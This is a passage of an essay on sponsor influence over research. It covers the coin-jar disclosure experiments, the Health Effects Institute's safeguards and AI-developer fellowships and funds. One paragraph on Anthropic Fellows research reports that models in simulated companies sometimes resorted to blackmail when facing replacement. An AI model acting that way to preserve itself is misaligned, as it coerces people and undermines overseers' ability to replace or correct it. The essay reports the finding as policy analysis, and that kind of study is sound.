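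The simulation shows that industrial selection can happen, but not how often it does. The simulated sponsor knows exactly how lenient each researcher's method is. A real sponsor can read the researchers' earlier papers but still has to guess. Beyermann, in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit the effect by reducing the variety of methods. If so, AI safety research, which has few agreed tests, is probably more exposed than drug research.

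Personal integrity doesn't protect researchers from industrial selection, because the process works even on honest people. Disclosing funding doesn't remove the effect either. A reader in 1986 could have ignored every industry-funded paper and still been misled by papers without industry funding that used the same method.

### Does disclosure help?

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could sway a researcher's judgement or make a reasonable outsider doubt it. The usual remedy is still disclosure, which is meant to let readers allow for the tie.

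Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw it only briefly from a distance. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, their suggestions averaged $16.48. When they earned more for high estimates, the average was $20.16 if the estimators weren't told about the incentive and $24.16 if they were. Estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not enough, and they made larger errors than those who weren't.

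Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel they owe the listener less once they have given a warning. In a later experiment with house prices, estimators were again worse off after disclosure.

In another experiment, advisers stood to gain if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people advised to choose it, 52% did so when the adviser's interest was hidden and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt that refusing it would amount to an accusation. The pressure eased when they could choose in private. Since people usually read research in private, this result probably matters less for published papers than the coin-jar result does.

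Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. It did so when advisers could build reputations and listeners got feedback, when listeners could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain helped run the original coin-jar study and so has a stake in the dispute, but the reply seems right for research, where a biased author usually believes the result. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave coin-jar advisers reputations to protect and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

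Evidence from a real journal suggests that disclosure has little effect on reviewers' scores in either direction. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 838 reviewers at a journal of emergency medicine. Reviewers who saw conflict-of-interest declarations gave manuscripts an average of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. Even manuscripts with declared conflicts scored no lower when reviewers knew about them. The reviewers nevertheless believed that they could correct for conflicts.

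Researchers may be slightly more responsive to disclosures when they decide what to cite. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) studied medical authors who declared a conflict for the first time after journals tightened their rules. Citations to those authors' earlier papers fell by up to 7% relative to a comparison group. But across the whole sample, articles with declared conflicts had more than two and a half times as many citations as other articles, apparently because drug companies work with productive, highly regarded researchers. Either industrial selection or companies hiring the best people they can find would produce this pattern.

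When asked directly, people say they discount much more. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, described economics papers to economists and members of the US public, then revealed a randomly chosen conflict. On average, this cut trust in the findings by 28%. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee cut it by only 44%. Trust fell by 52% if a company that supplied data kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12% if it had waived that right.

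These figures measure suspicion rather than bias. A survey that points out a conflict of interest will also get a stronger reaction than a disclosure line at the end of a paper. Still, the respondents were right to care about control as well as the size of the payment. Disclosure is most useful when it reveals the terms of the funding, because outsiders can then judge whether those terms leave the researchers independent.

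### The seven checks

The seven checks turn the routes of influence into questions that outsiders can answer from documents. The cut-off points are matters of judgement.

| Check | Question | Document | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source of money | Who pays, and what share does each sponsor provide? | Accounts or a list of funders with amounts | Sponsors with the same interest provide no more than half | They provide more than half |
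| 2. Agenda | Who chooses the questions and tests? | Charter, research plan or call for proposals | People independent of the sponsor choose, and may pick questions whose answers could cost it money | The sponsor chooses or has a veto |
| 3. Selection | Who picks the recipients? | Selection rules and a list of panel members, showing who appointed them | A panel that the sponsor neither appoints nor sits on | The sponsor's staff or appointees pick or approve recipients |
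| 4. Access | Who controls the data or models? | Access agreement | Fixed terms cover what the question requires, and the sponsor cannot withdraw access over findings | The sponsor decides case by case or can withdraw access at will |
| 5. Publication | Who can delay or edit the findings? | Publication clause in the contract | Researchers decide; the sponsor may comment within a short, fixed period | The sponsor can edit, block or indefinitely delay a paper |
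| 6. Renewal | Who can end the money, and how soon? | Grant term and termination clause | Funding lasts for years, and an independent body decides on renewal | The sponsor can stop at short notice or decides alone on renewal |
| 7. Personal stakes | What jobs, shares or family ties do the researchers have? | Signed public declarations and rules on stepping aside | People with a significant stake in the sponsor take no part in judging its product | People with such a stake judge the product, or nobody has to declare one |

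If the document isn't public, the programme fails that check, however good its terms may be.

The limit in the first check is one half because a programme that gets most of its money from one side may not survive if that side leaves. Companies in the same industry count as one side, since they would all lose from the same finding.

An independent panel is enough to pass the third check, but its criteria are also worth checking. If it ranks applicants by how much they have published, it may reward people the sponsor has already funded, as the public agency did in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

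The fifth check lets the sponsor comment because sponsors may have a legitimate reason to see a paper early, such as protecting personal data. A good contract lists these reasons and sets a deadline for comments, after which the researchers can publish.

The standard form that thousands of medical journals use is a good start for the seventh check. As John and colleagues quote it, the form covers the past 36 months and gives examples such as employment, grants, patents and shares. The examples don't include family ties or jobs the author hopes to get, and a declaration should cover both. Hopes are hard to verify, but job applications and negotiations are facts a researcher can declare.

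Adding up the passes would be misleading, because one fail can undo several of them. A researcher who is free to publish but needs the sponsor's approval for next year's salary isn't very free. A guarantee of publication is worth less if the sponsor has withheld the data that matter. In a current collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, journals agree to publish the studies whatever the results. But according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the four participating labs may not ask what content teenage users saw. The labs therefore can't follow up on Meta's own research, which had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

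## How the Health Effects Institute separates sponsors from science

The Health Effects Institute is a nonprofit organisation in Boston that pays for research into how air pollution affects health. Most of its money comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and from the companies that make the vehicles. Both have a lot to gain or lose from the findings. The institute consults them about which questions to study, but gives them no part in choosing the researchers, overseeing the work or reviewing the results.

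### Origins

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require vehicle manufacturers to test the health effects of their emissions. In a talk called *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Dan Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, said that the EPA and the industry got on badly and that each produced "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. By his account, the EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives looked for a way to produce research both could trust in 1978 and 1979, and the institute opened in 1980.

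Roger McClellan (2016), a toxicologist advising a mining trade group, gave a less flattering account in *Critique of Health Effects Institute Special Report 19*. He wrote that the law required something impossible. Manufacturers had to certify that their engines posed no health risk, even if the engines met every emission limit, and the EPA had to certify that the manufacturers were right. On this account, paying for joint research was a "good intentions" substitute for a certification that nobody could honestly make.

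If McClellan is right, the car makers got something valuable for their money. That doesn't count against the institute, but it helps explain why its terms were so much better than those of the tobacco industry's Council. The car makers had a legal duty to meet and had to agree on the rules with their regulator, whereas the tobacco companies volunteered their pledge and wrote the rules themselves.

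The EPA also needed help. Sheila Jasanoff (1992), who studies how governments use science, recounts in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* that critics had faulted the agency's studies for missing controls, poorly validated methods and a lack of competent peer review. By the late 1970s these disputes had begun to overwhelm the agency. The EPA and car makers were unlikely to accept each other's research.

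The institute's first chairman, who served until 2001, was Archibald Cox, the law professor whom President Nixon had forced out as special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal. Either sponsor would have found it hard to portray Cox as someone who gave in to pressure.

### From research plan to published report

In February 2025 the Health Effects Institute published a study of births by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and colleagues. According to its 2025 annual report, the researchers found that local measures against traffic congestion seemed to have done little to prevent poor birth outcomes, but that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably helped. Car makers had helped to pay for the study, which provided evidence in favour of regulating cars.

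The process starts with a research plan, which the institute rewrites every five years after consulting the EPA, the companies and others. Hystad's subject, whether rules on air pollution improve health, was a theme of the plan for 2015 to 2020, summarised in EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, and of the next plan, set out in EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*.

The institute then invites applications. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award records, reproduces a description of the process from the EPA's latest grant. The institute expects to issue about one open call a year, each leading to four to eight studies. Outside experts assess the applications, then the institute's Research Committee reviews them again and chooses among them. The board of directors gives final approval after examining how the committee made its selection. Sponsors take no part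 in the process. All 11 members of the Research Committee in 2025 came from universities.

The Research Committee also oversees the studies while they are under way. Researchers may publish in scientific journals, but they must give the institute a final report on every analysis they performed. This is probably the institute's most useful rule, because it guards against selective publication by requiring researchers to report even the disappointing analyses they leave out of journal articles.

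A separate Review Committee then assesses the report, and the institute can inspect all the underlying data. Nobody sat on both committees in 2025. The separation makes sense because people who chose a study and oversaw it for years will usually want it to have gone well. The reviewers write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses and on how it fits with other research. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the result.

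Outsiders can partly check that it does so. The annual report lists the studies in progress and marks those under review, so anyone who compares the lists from year to year can ask about a study that disappears.

The institute takes no position on policy. Greenbaum explained that the board didn't want later findings to look like support for a position it had already taken.

When a question calls for a judgement on existing research instead of a new study, the board appoints a special panel. *HEI's Processes for Special Reports* requires panel members to declare payments of more than $3,000 from the past 36 months, along with investments, patents and other financial ties. A staff scientist who had no part in writing the report recruits outside reviewers, usually four to ten.

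This is one of the weaker parts of the design. The policy requires members to disclose their interests but sets no level at which they must step aside. The coin jar experiments suggest that disclosure alone may not help much. Weighing other people's studies also leaves a panel a lot of room for judgement, as it did in the passive smoking reviews.

### Where the sponsors have a say

According to Greenbaum, the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of the institute's board. The board then appoints the Research and Review Committees without consulting the sponsors.

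Each side can therefore block the other's favourites. This is a big improvement on the tobacco industry's Council, where the companies alone chose the scientific advisers. This veto may also keep out good scientists who have said anything controversial, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

The arrangement works best when the sponsors want different things. A regulator defending its rules and a company subject to them usually do, so their joint approval of a board member offers some assurance of independence. But a government's interests can change. The record of the EPA's 2025 grant links it to three of the agency's goals: clean air, American energy dominance, and protecting and bringing back American car industry jobs. These general priorities aren't evidence that anyone has interfered with the research, but they show that the EPA isn't simply the public's representative against the car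 makers. If both sponsors wanted the same answer, two vetoes would offer little more protection than one. The same caution applies to other joint funds, including the UK's Alignment Project, a partial counterpart in AI safety.

Sponsors also influence the research plan, but it isn't clear how much. HigherGov's copy of the grant description refers in one place to needs identified "through consultation with EPA, industry sponsors, and other stakeholders" and in another to needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". Sponsors would have much more power under the second wording.

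The institute has studied some questions whose answers could hurt its sponsors. It chose three teams to study the effects of very low levels of air pollution on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Evidence of harm at those levels would strengthen the case for tighter limits. A 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, a finding that car companies would probably not welcome. These examples are reassuring, but we can't tell from them whether sponsors have talked the institute out of studying other questions.

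The sponsors' remaining power is to stop paying. The plan and the funding are renewed every five years, which Greenbaum presented as a chance to refocus the research. The institute therefore also asks its sponsors what they want to know at around the time they are deciding whether to continue funding it.

### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

The best-known test of the institute's independence came after the EPA set new air quality standards in 1997. The agency had relied on studies linking early death to fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. Harvard researchers did one of the studies in six American cities, and another used data from the American Cancer Society.

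Lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether the studies were reliable. Letting someone else analyse the data was the obvious check, but the data included private information about the participants. Giving the data to the companies' consultants would have put their privacy at risk, and a check by the EPA would not have convinced anyone who already distrusted the agency. According to Greenbaum, the EPA, the industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis.

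The Health Effects Institute organised an independent reanalysis, with access to all the data and protection for the participants' privacy. It published the results in 2000, and they confirmed the original findings.

The EPA had issued its standards before the institute's reanalysis. The reanalysis removed an argument for undoing them, and the EPA kept the standards and later tightened them.

The reanalysis is good evidence of the institute's independence, because the industry helped pay for a check on studies it disliked and the result went against it. The result did suit the institute's other sponsor, the EPA, so it doesn't show that the institute can reach findings unwelcome to both. But both sponsors had asked for the work before they knew which of them the result would favor.

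A reanalysis can catch mistakes and show whether a result depends on one questionable choice of method, but it uses the same people and measurements, so it can't show that the result would hold in a different population.

A decade earlier, the EPA had been the sponsor embarrassed by a study. Jasanoff recounts that problems had come to light in carbon monoxide research by Wilbert Aronow, a consultant to the agency. The EPA asked the institute for a new study, which researchers at several centres conducted. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in 1989, and the institute published the full report with its reviewers' assessment. Despite the earlier problems, the findings caused no political fight.

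Congress was impressed enough by the institute's work to set aside $2 million in the EPA's 1989 budget for the institute to study asbestos. The institute created a sister organisation on the same principles, funded by an EPA grant and matching money from industry.

### Is it still half and half?

The Health Effects Institute "typically receives balanced funding" from the EPA and the vehicle industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. People often describe it as half government and half industry, but the accounts in its 2025 annual report show that the split is not always even. The shares in the last two rows are calculated from those accounts.

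| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Other income | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |
| EPA share of EPA and industry money, with energy contracts | 56% | 58% |
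| EPA share of EPA and industry money, without energy contracts | 45% | 30% |

The EPA pays slightly more than industry if the energy contracts are included, but those contracts fund a separate programme that mainly studies the exposures of people living near oil and gas wells. Without them, industry gave $2.36 for every dollar from the EPA in the year to June 2025, or 70% of their combined funding. That share would be well over the limit of one half in the first of the seven checks.

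That 70% is probably an upper limit, because the accounts give a single figure for industry contributions, some of which may not have gone to the core programme. Besides the vehicle makers, the institute's supporters include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, helps to pay for its summer fellowships. If the single figure includes money from these groups for energy research or fellowships, industry's share of the core programme is below 70%. But the two sides would have paid equally only if about $3 million of the $5.25 million had gone elsewhere. The institute could settle the matter by adding a line or two to its accounts.

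Timing may explain part of the drop in EPA grants. The agency's previous grant ran until the end of March 2025 and its next one began in September, so neither covered the last three months of the accounting year. Three months of funding at the previous year's rate comes to about $1.1 million, or roughly half of the drop.

The new grant is also smaller. EPA awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020 and, according to EPA records, the same amount for 2020 to 2025. HigherGov lists $15 million for the five years from September 2025, a cut from $5 million a year to $3 million before inflation. If industry contributions stay at $5.25 million a year and all go to the core programme, EPA's share will be about 36%.

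This changes how much damage the companies could do by leaving, but it gives them no more formal power. They still can't choose a study or edit a report, and the EPA must still agree to the board. The institute isn't in a good position to absorb a loss of funding. It spent about $2.2 million more than it received in the year to June 2024 and about $2.5 million more the following year. Over the two years, its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million. Only $2.1 million of what remained was free of donors' restrictions, enough for about seven weeks of spending.

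The institute could probably ignore a sponsor's complaint about any single study, but ignoring a sponsor that was thinking of leaving would be much harder. Good committees can't fix this weakness, which is the biggest in the model.

### Critics and replies

In 1986 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the institute in *Air Quality Standards*. The review was mostly favourable. Officials at the EPA and in the industry considered the research credible, objective and of high quality. Because industry paid half the cost, the EPA also got two dollars' worth of research for every federal dollar. GAO found no reason to stop the funding.

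When the officials gave this verdict, only four of the institute's 49 projects were complete, so they were partly judging its promise. Still, it is significant that two sponsors with opposing interests trusted the work.

GAO's main concern was the relevance of the research. The EPA considered at least 44% of it highly relevant to current regulation and policy, so up to 56% may not have been. GAO suggested that the agency and the institute talk more openly so that they could agree on more relevant projects.

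The EPA would presumably have found more of the research relevant if it had commissioned the studies itself, but the industry would then have had less reason to believe them. Research that both sides accept is worth some loss of relevance. GAO's remedy is reasonable as long as the dialogue is limited to priorities. Letting the EPA, or anyone else with a stake in the results, pick the projects would be a mistake.

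In her history, Jasanoff argues that the EPA, under constant attack, came to defend its science more by pointing to the procedures behind it than by arguing that its claims were true. Outside bodies such as the institute helped it do so. But a procedure that everyone accepts can end an argument without producing the right answer, so the approval of both sponsors is evidence only that they accept the institute's procedures. The Six Cities reanalysis is better evidence for the institute than GAO's interviews because it put disputed findings to a test they could have failed.

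#### The diesel report

Industry's most detailed objection concerns diesel exhaust and lung cancer. In 2012 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in humans. Much of the new evidence came from two American studies, one of 12,315 workers at eight mines, 198 of whom died of lung cancer, and one of 31,135 truckers, 779 of whom died of it.

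The EPA and the engine manufacturers asked the institute whether the studies were good enough to estimate how much cancer a given amount of exhaust causes. A panel of nine scientists concluded in 2015 that the studies provided "a useful basis" for such estimates, particularly for older diesel engines. It added that anyone using them should account for their uncertainties.

McClellan considers even this too generous. Neither study had measured how much exhaust each person breathed in. The researchers on the mining study had to estimate this from engine power, mine ventilation and past carbon monoxide measurements. Other analysts, funded by a coalition organised by the engine makers' trade association, estimated the exposures without using carbon monoxide. The rise in lung cancer risk with exposure was then about five times smaller than in the original analysis. When they also allowed for radon,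 a radioactive gas found in some mines that can itself cause lung cancer, the rise was about twelve times smaller and no longer statistically significant.

McClellan also complains that nobody on the panel had experience with underground mines that use diesel equipment, and that the panel turned down an invitation to visit one. He adds that the results have little relevance to modern engines, which are much cleaner.

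The panel singled out older engines, which answers the last point. The refusal to visit a mine also seems less serious than it sounds. By McClellan's account, the most important exposures took place in 1982 or earlier, so a tour three decades later would have revealed little about them. A mining engineer on the panel might have been useful, though, because so much depended on how the researchers had reconstructed the exposures.

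The dispute over exposure is harder to dismiss. If two defensible methods give results that differ by a factor of five or twelve, any estimate of the risk will be very uncertain. But McClellan himself uses the competing analyses to suggest upper and lower limits for the danger of old diesel exhaust, which is close to the panel's view that the data are useful if one takes the uncertainty seriously.

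McClellan was advising an industry with a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it. The institute's panel endorsed the original studies even though engine makers helped to fund the institute, asked for the report, and had organised the analysis that made diesel look less dangerous.

#### Does more research mean more delay?

Critics on the other side worry that regulators use research as a reason to wait. A second GAO audit from 1986, published in December and also titled *Air Quality Standards*, found that the EPA sometimes delayed standards while it waited for studies to finish. The new results could then require further reviews and comment periods, which started another cycle of delay. GAO conceded that it was hard to blame the agency for wanting to consider new research.

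Pusateri and Shrader-Frechette (2015) make a stronger version of the charge in *Flawed Scientific-Evidence Standards Delay Diesel Regulations*. They argue that the EPA should have listed diesel particles as a hazardous air pollutant, which would have led to stricter rules. They attribute 21,000 avoidable American deaths a year to the particles. The EPA had replied that it lacked a reliable figure for the cancer risk at a given level of exposure, good data on low exposures, and a clear account of how the particles cause cancer.

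Pusateri and Shrader-Frechette answer that one can know that something causes cancer long before knowing how it does so or exactly how much cancer it causes. John Snow, a London physician, had the handle taken off a contaminated water pump before anyone understood how germs cause cholera. The EPA estimated that the average lifetime cancer risk from diesel exhaust was between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Even the lowest figure was ten times the one-in-a-million level that Pusateri and Shrader-Frechette take as the threshold for regulation, so a more precise estimate could hardly have changed the decision about whether to regulate.

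They criticize the EPA and the diesel and trucking industries, which they accuse of trying to block studies while insisting that regulation should wait for those studies. The Health Effects Institute appears only in their references, as the publisher or host of material they cite, and they don't accuse it of anything.

The criticism may still apply to the institute, since even good research can serve a delaying strategy. The institute's refusal to take positions on policy protects its reputation, but it makes this problem worse in one respect, because the institute won't say that the evidence is strong enough that the government should act.

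However, the institute's record doesn't suggest that it serves to delay regulation. The EPA set the 1997 standards before the Six Cities reanalysis, and the reanalysis supported them. The diesel panel concluded that existing studies could support an estimate of the risk, when it could easily have asked for another decade of research. That conclusion weakened one of the EPA's reasons for waiting. The panel let the EPA decide whether it needed such an estimate before acting.

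## Grants and fellowships from AI developers

AI safety has no exact counterpart to the Health Effects Institute. AI developers support outside researchers through pooled funds, grants, fellowships and free computing, and some of these arrangements give researchers much more independence than others.

### The developers' case

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do alignment research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no advantage in many other useful kinds. Outside teams can test different assumptions and develop theories that don't fit any one company's plans. Their work will matter most if today's methods stop working as AI advances.

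This is a good argument, but it only supports funding that leaves researchers free to choose their own research. A grantee who works through the sponsor's list of questions mostly serves as extra staff for the company.

Anthropic launched its fellowship to widen the pool of people working on AI safety. It said at the time that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in the field but unsure how to move into it.

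Developers can also point out that other money is scarce. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, about what stops them from running studies with human participants. The main obstacles were lack of time, funding and access to participants. Such studies are unusually expensive, so the survey doesn't show how short of money the rest of the field is. But public grants can be small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, offers at most £200,000 a project through its Challenge Fund, according to its *Grants*. Its Alignment Project, which combines public and company money, typically pays up to £1 million.

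### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Forum set up the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, in October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, some of the money came from the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor.

At first, the companies had some distance from the fund's decisions. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Forum said that the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, would run the fund with help from a committee of independent experts. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since.

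The fund's independence depended on one contractor, Meridian, and when Meridian closed, an association of the sponsors took over. Nothing suggests that the companies pushed Meridian out. The Health Effects Institute is less vulnerable to this kind of loss because it has its own board and committees.

The second round of grants shows why the change matters. In its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, the Forum named 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each. It had asked for proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge, and received more than 100. The Forum mentioned "a rigorous review process" but didn't say who carried it out, so outsiders can't tell whether Meridian or the Forum picked the recipients. It also didn't say how long each grant lasts, who supervises the work, or what terms apply to publication.

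The fund pays for research that could embarrass its sponsors, which counts in its favour. Its main initial purpose was to develop ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. The 2025 recipients include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. By contrast, the tobacco industry's Council avoided the equivalent questions about smoking.

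The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and will presumably decide for itself which bottlenecks are urgent.

### OpenAI's grants and fellowship

OpenAI formed a Superalignment team in mid-2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered outsiders $10 million through OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research.

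OpenAI listed the research directions that interested it most but was open to others. It promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which is convenient for them but leaves little time for independent review. OpenAI didn't mention any such review.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and disbanded a successor team in February 2026. When a team closes, researchers keep the money it granted them, but those hoping for a second grant lose the people who approved the first.

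OpenAI's current scheme is the Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI reviews the applications and provides the mentors (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows get a monthly stipend and computing support, and can work in a shared space in Berkeley with other safety researchers. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Its announcement doesn't cover whether the company can review or delay the work, or how many fellows it hopes to hire.

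The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported on its dissolved safety teams. The timing is weak evidence, because a programme with dates, mentors and office space takes more than a few hours to arrange, though the company could have chosen when to announce it. The more serious criticism is that outside fellows can't replace the lost teams. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, while the fellows get no access to internal systems.

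The Next Web also described the fellows as working "at arm's length from the company". They work outside the company's offices, but OpenAI chooses, pays and mentors them, so their funding isn't at arm's length.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship began in early 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the stipend at just over $65,000 for the four months. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, for a total of roughly $125,000 each. At that rate, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, more than twice the original size of the AI Safety Fund, although earlier cohorts had different terms.

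Anthropic picks the fellows, who are not its employees. According to Anthropic, its researchers pitch project ideas that fit the company's research priorities, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. This makes sense as training, since newcomers rarely know which questions are worth four months of work. But it also means the company sets the agenda, and every project starts as an idea an employee was willing to propose.

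More than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time. If that share holds for all 200 fellows, at least 70 have joined the company. Anthropic says the programme has also helped many more to work on safety elsewhere. These are good results for a scheme meant to bring people into the field. They are a problem only if the fellows' work is treated as an outside check on Anthropic, because a fellow with roughly a one-in-three chance of a job there has a reason not to annoy their mentor, who may be asked whether to hire them.

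Hiring can also produce industrial selection. If Anthropic keeps the fellows whose methods it likes, and some of them mentor later fellows, those methods will spread.

The fellows have published some unflattering results. In one project, they put 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. This is some evidence that fellows are free to publish. It would be stronger if the finding had hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, or if Anthropic didn't already warn the public that AI could be dangerous. Another fellow developed a quick way to block new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The method became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's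 own products, so some of this research is also useful product development.

More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and Anthropic aims for a public output from each project. Outsiders can't tell what happened to the other fellows' work. Some fellows may not have finished yet, and some projects will have failed for ordinary reasons, but outsiders can't rule out selective publication. Anthropic could adopt a smaller version of the Health Effects Institute's rule on final reports by publishing a paragraph on each project that didn't lead to a paper.

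### Free computing and model access

Sponsors often give credits instead of cash. Cloud credits pay for rented computers, on which researchers can run any model they can download. API credits pay for the use of a developer's own model through its public interface, and work only while the developer keeps the account open. Researchers who depend on API credits are therefore in a weaker position if the developer dislikes their findings.

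The Alignment Project offers both cloud credits and API credits. The cloud credits come from Amazon Web Services and are worth up to £5 million, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project. OpenAI's fellows get API credits.

API access lets outside researchers measure how a released model behaves, but it generally doesn't let them find out why, examine the training data or test unreleased versions. A developer can therefore give out generous API credits and still prevent outsiders from investigating questions that only its own staff can answer.

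### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is AI safety's closest equivalent to the Health Effects Institute. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, AWS, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, charities and public research funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, which raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

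Demand far exceeded the money available. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the £27 million were divided equally, each project would receive £450,000. At that rate, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and OpenAI's contribution for about 12. The best practical argument for letting developers contribute is that their money pays for additional projects like these 12.

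#### Who chose the projects

AISI's own researchers judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. About 94% of all rejections came at this stage, including those for failing basic eligibility checks. The researchers then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a Selection Board made the final decisions. The researchers who had helped the applicants couldn't sit on the panel, because they might have favoured proposals they had worked on. The Health Effects Institute separates its two committees for much the same reason.

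The companies could also influence which applications are funded. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final decisions would take these reviews into account. The Health Effects Institute gives its sponsors no such opportunity.

OpenAI probably didn't influence the first round. It says its grant did not change the selection process and funded more of the projects that experts had already vetted. But Anthropic and AWS belonged to the coalition from the start. When AISI announced the awards, it didn't say who sat on the Selection Board or whether either company had scored proposals. The companies may have taken no part in selection, but a rule that allows them to is a weakness even if nobody has used it yet.

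Funders can also earmark their money, as Canada did when it reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research. Earmarking by country seems harmless, but a company that could earmark money by topic would have much more influence.

#### Who set the agenda

AISI wrote the research priorities and was willing to consider proposals outside them. Expert advisers guide the project's overall direction. AISI lists seven, including Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. Another adviser, listed as still to be confirmed, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Two of the seven advisers can't dictate an agenda, but a sponsor's board member shouldn't be an adviser.

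A third adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants. Advisers to the tobacco industry's Council also received grants from it. Bengio's tie is to a recipient rather than a company, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications. It would still be useful to know whether Bengio had any part in the decision on LawZero's grant.

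Most of the money seems to go to possible solutions. AISI asked for ways to prevent AI systems from doing harm, though it also accepted projects on new threats. Its highlighted projects include one on making the outcome of AI training more predictable and one that applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI. This research is valuable, and sponsors have little reason to distort it, because a disappointing result wouldn't reduce their sales. For the same reason, funding it is a weaker test of a research pledge than funding an investigation into whether a product already on sale is dangerous.

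The UK government's interests also overlap with the companies'. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government praised alignment research for building public trust in technologies that are changing public services and creating jobs. A government that hopes AI will bring growth has less reason to watch AI companies closely than the EPA has to watch car makers. AISI also needs developers to let it test their models.

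#### Does industry pay more than half?

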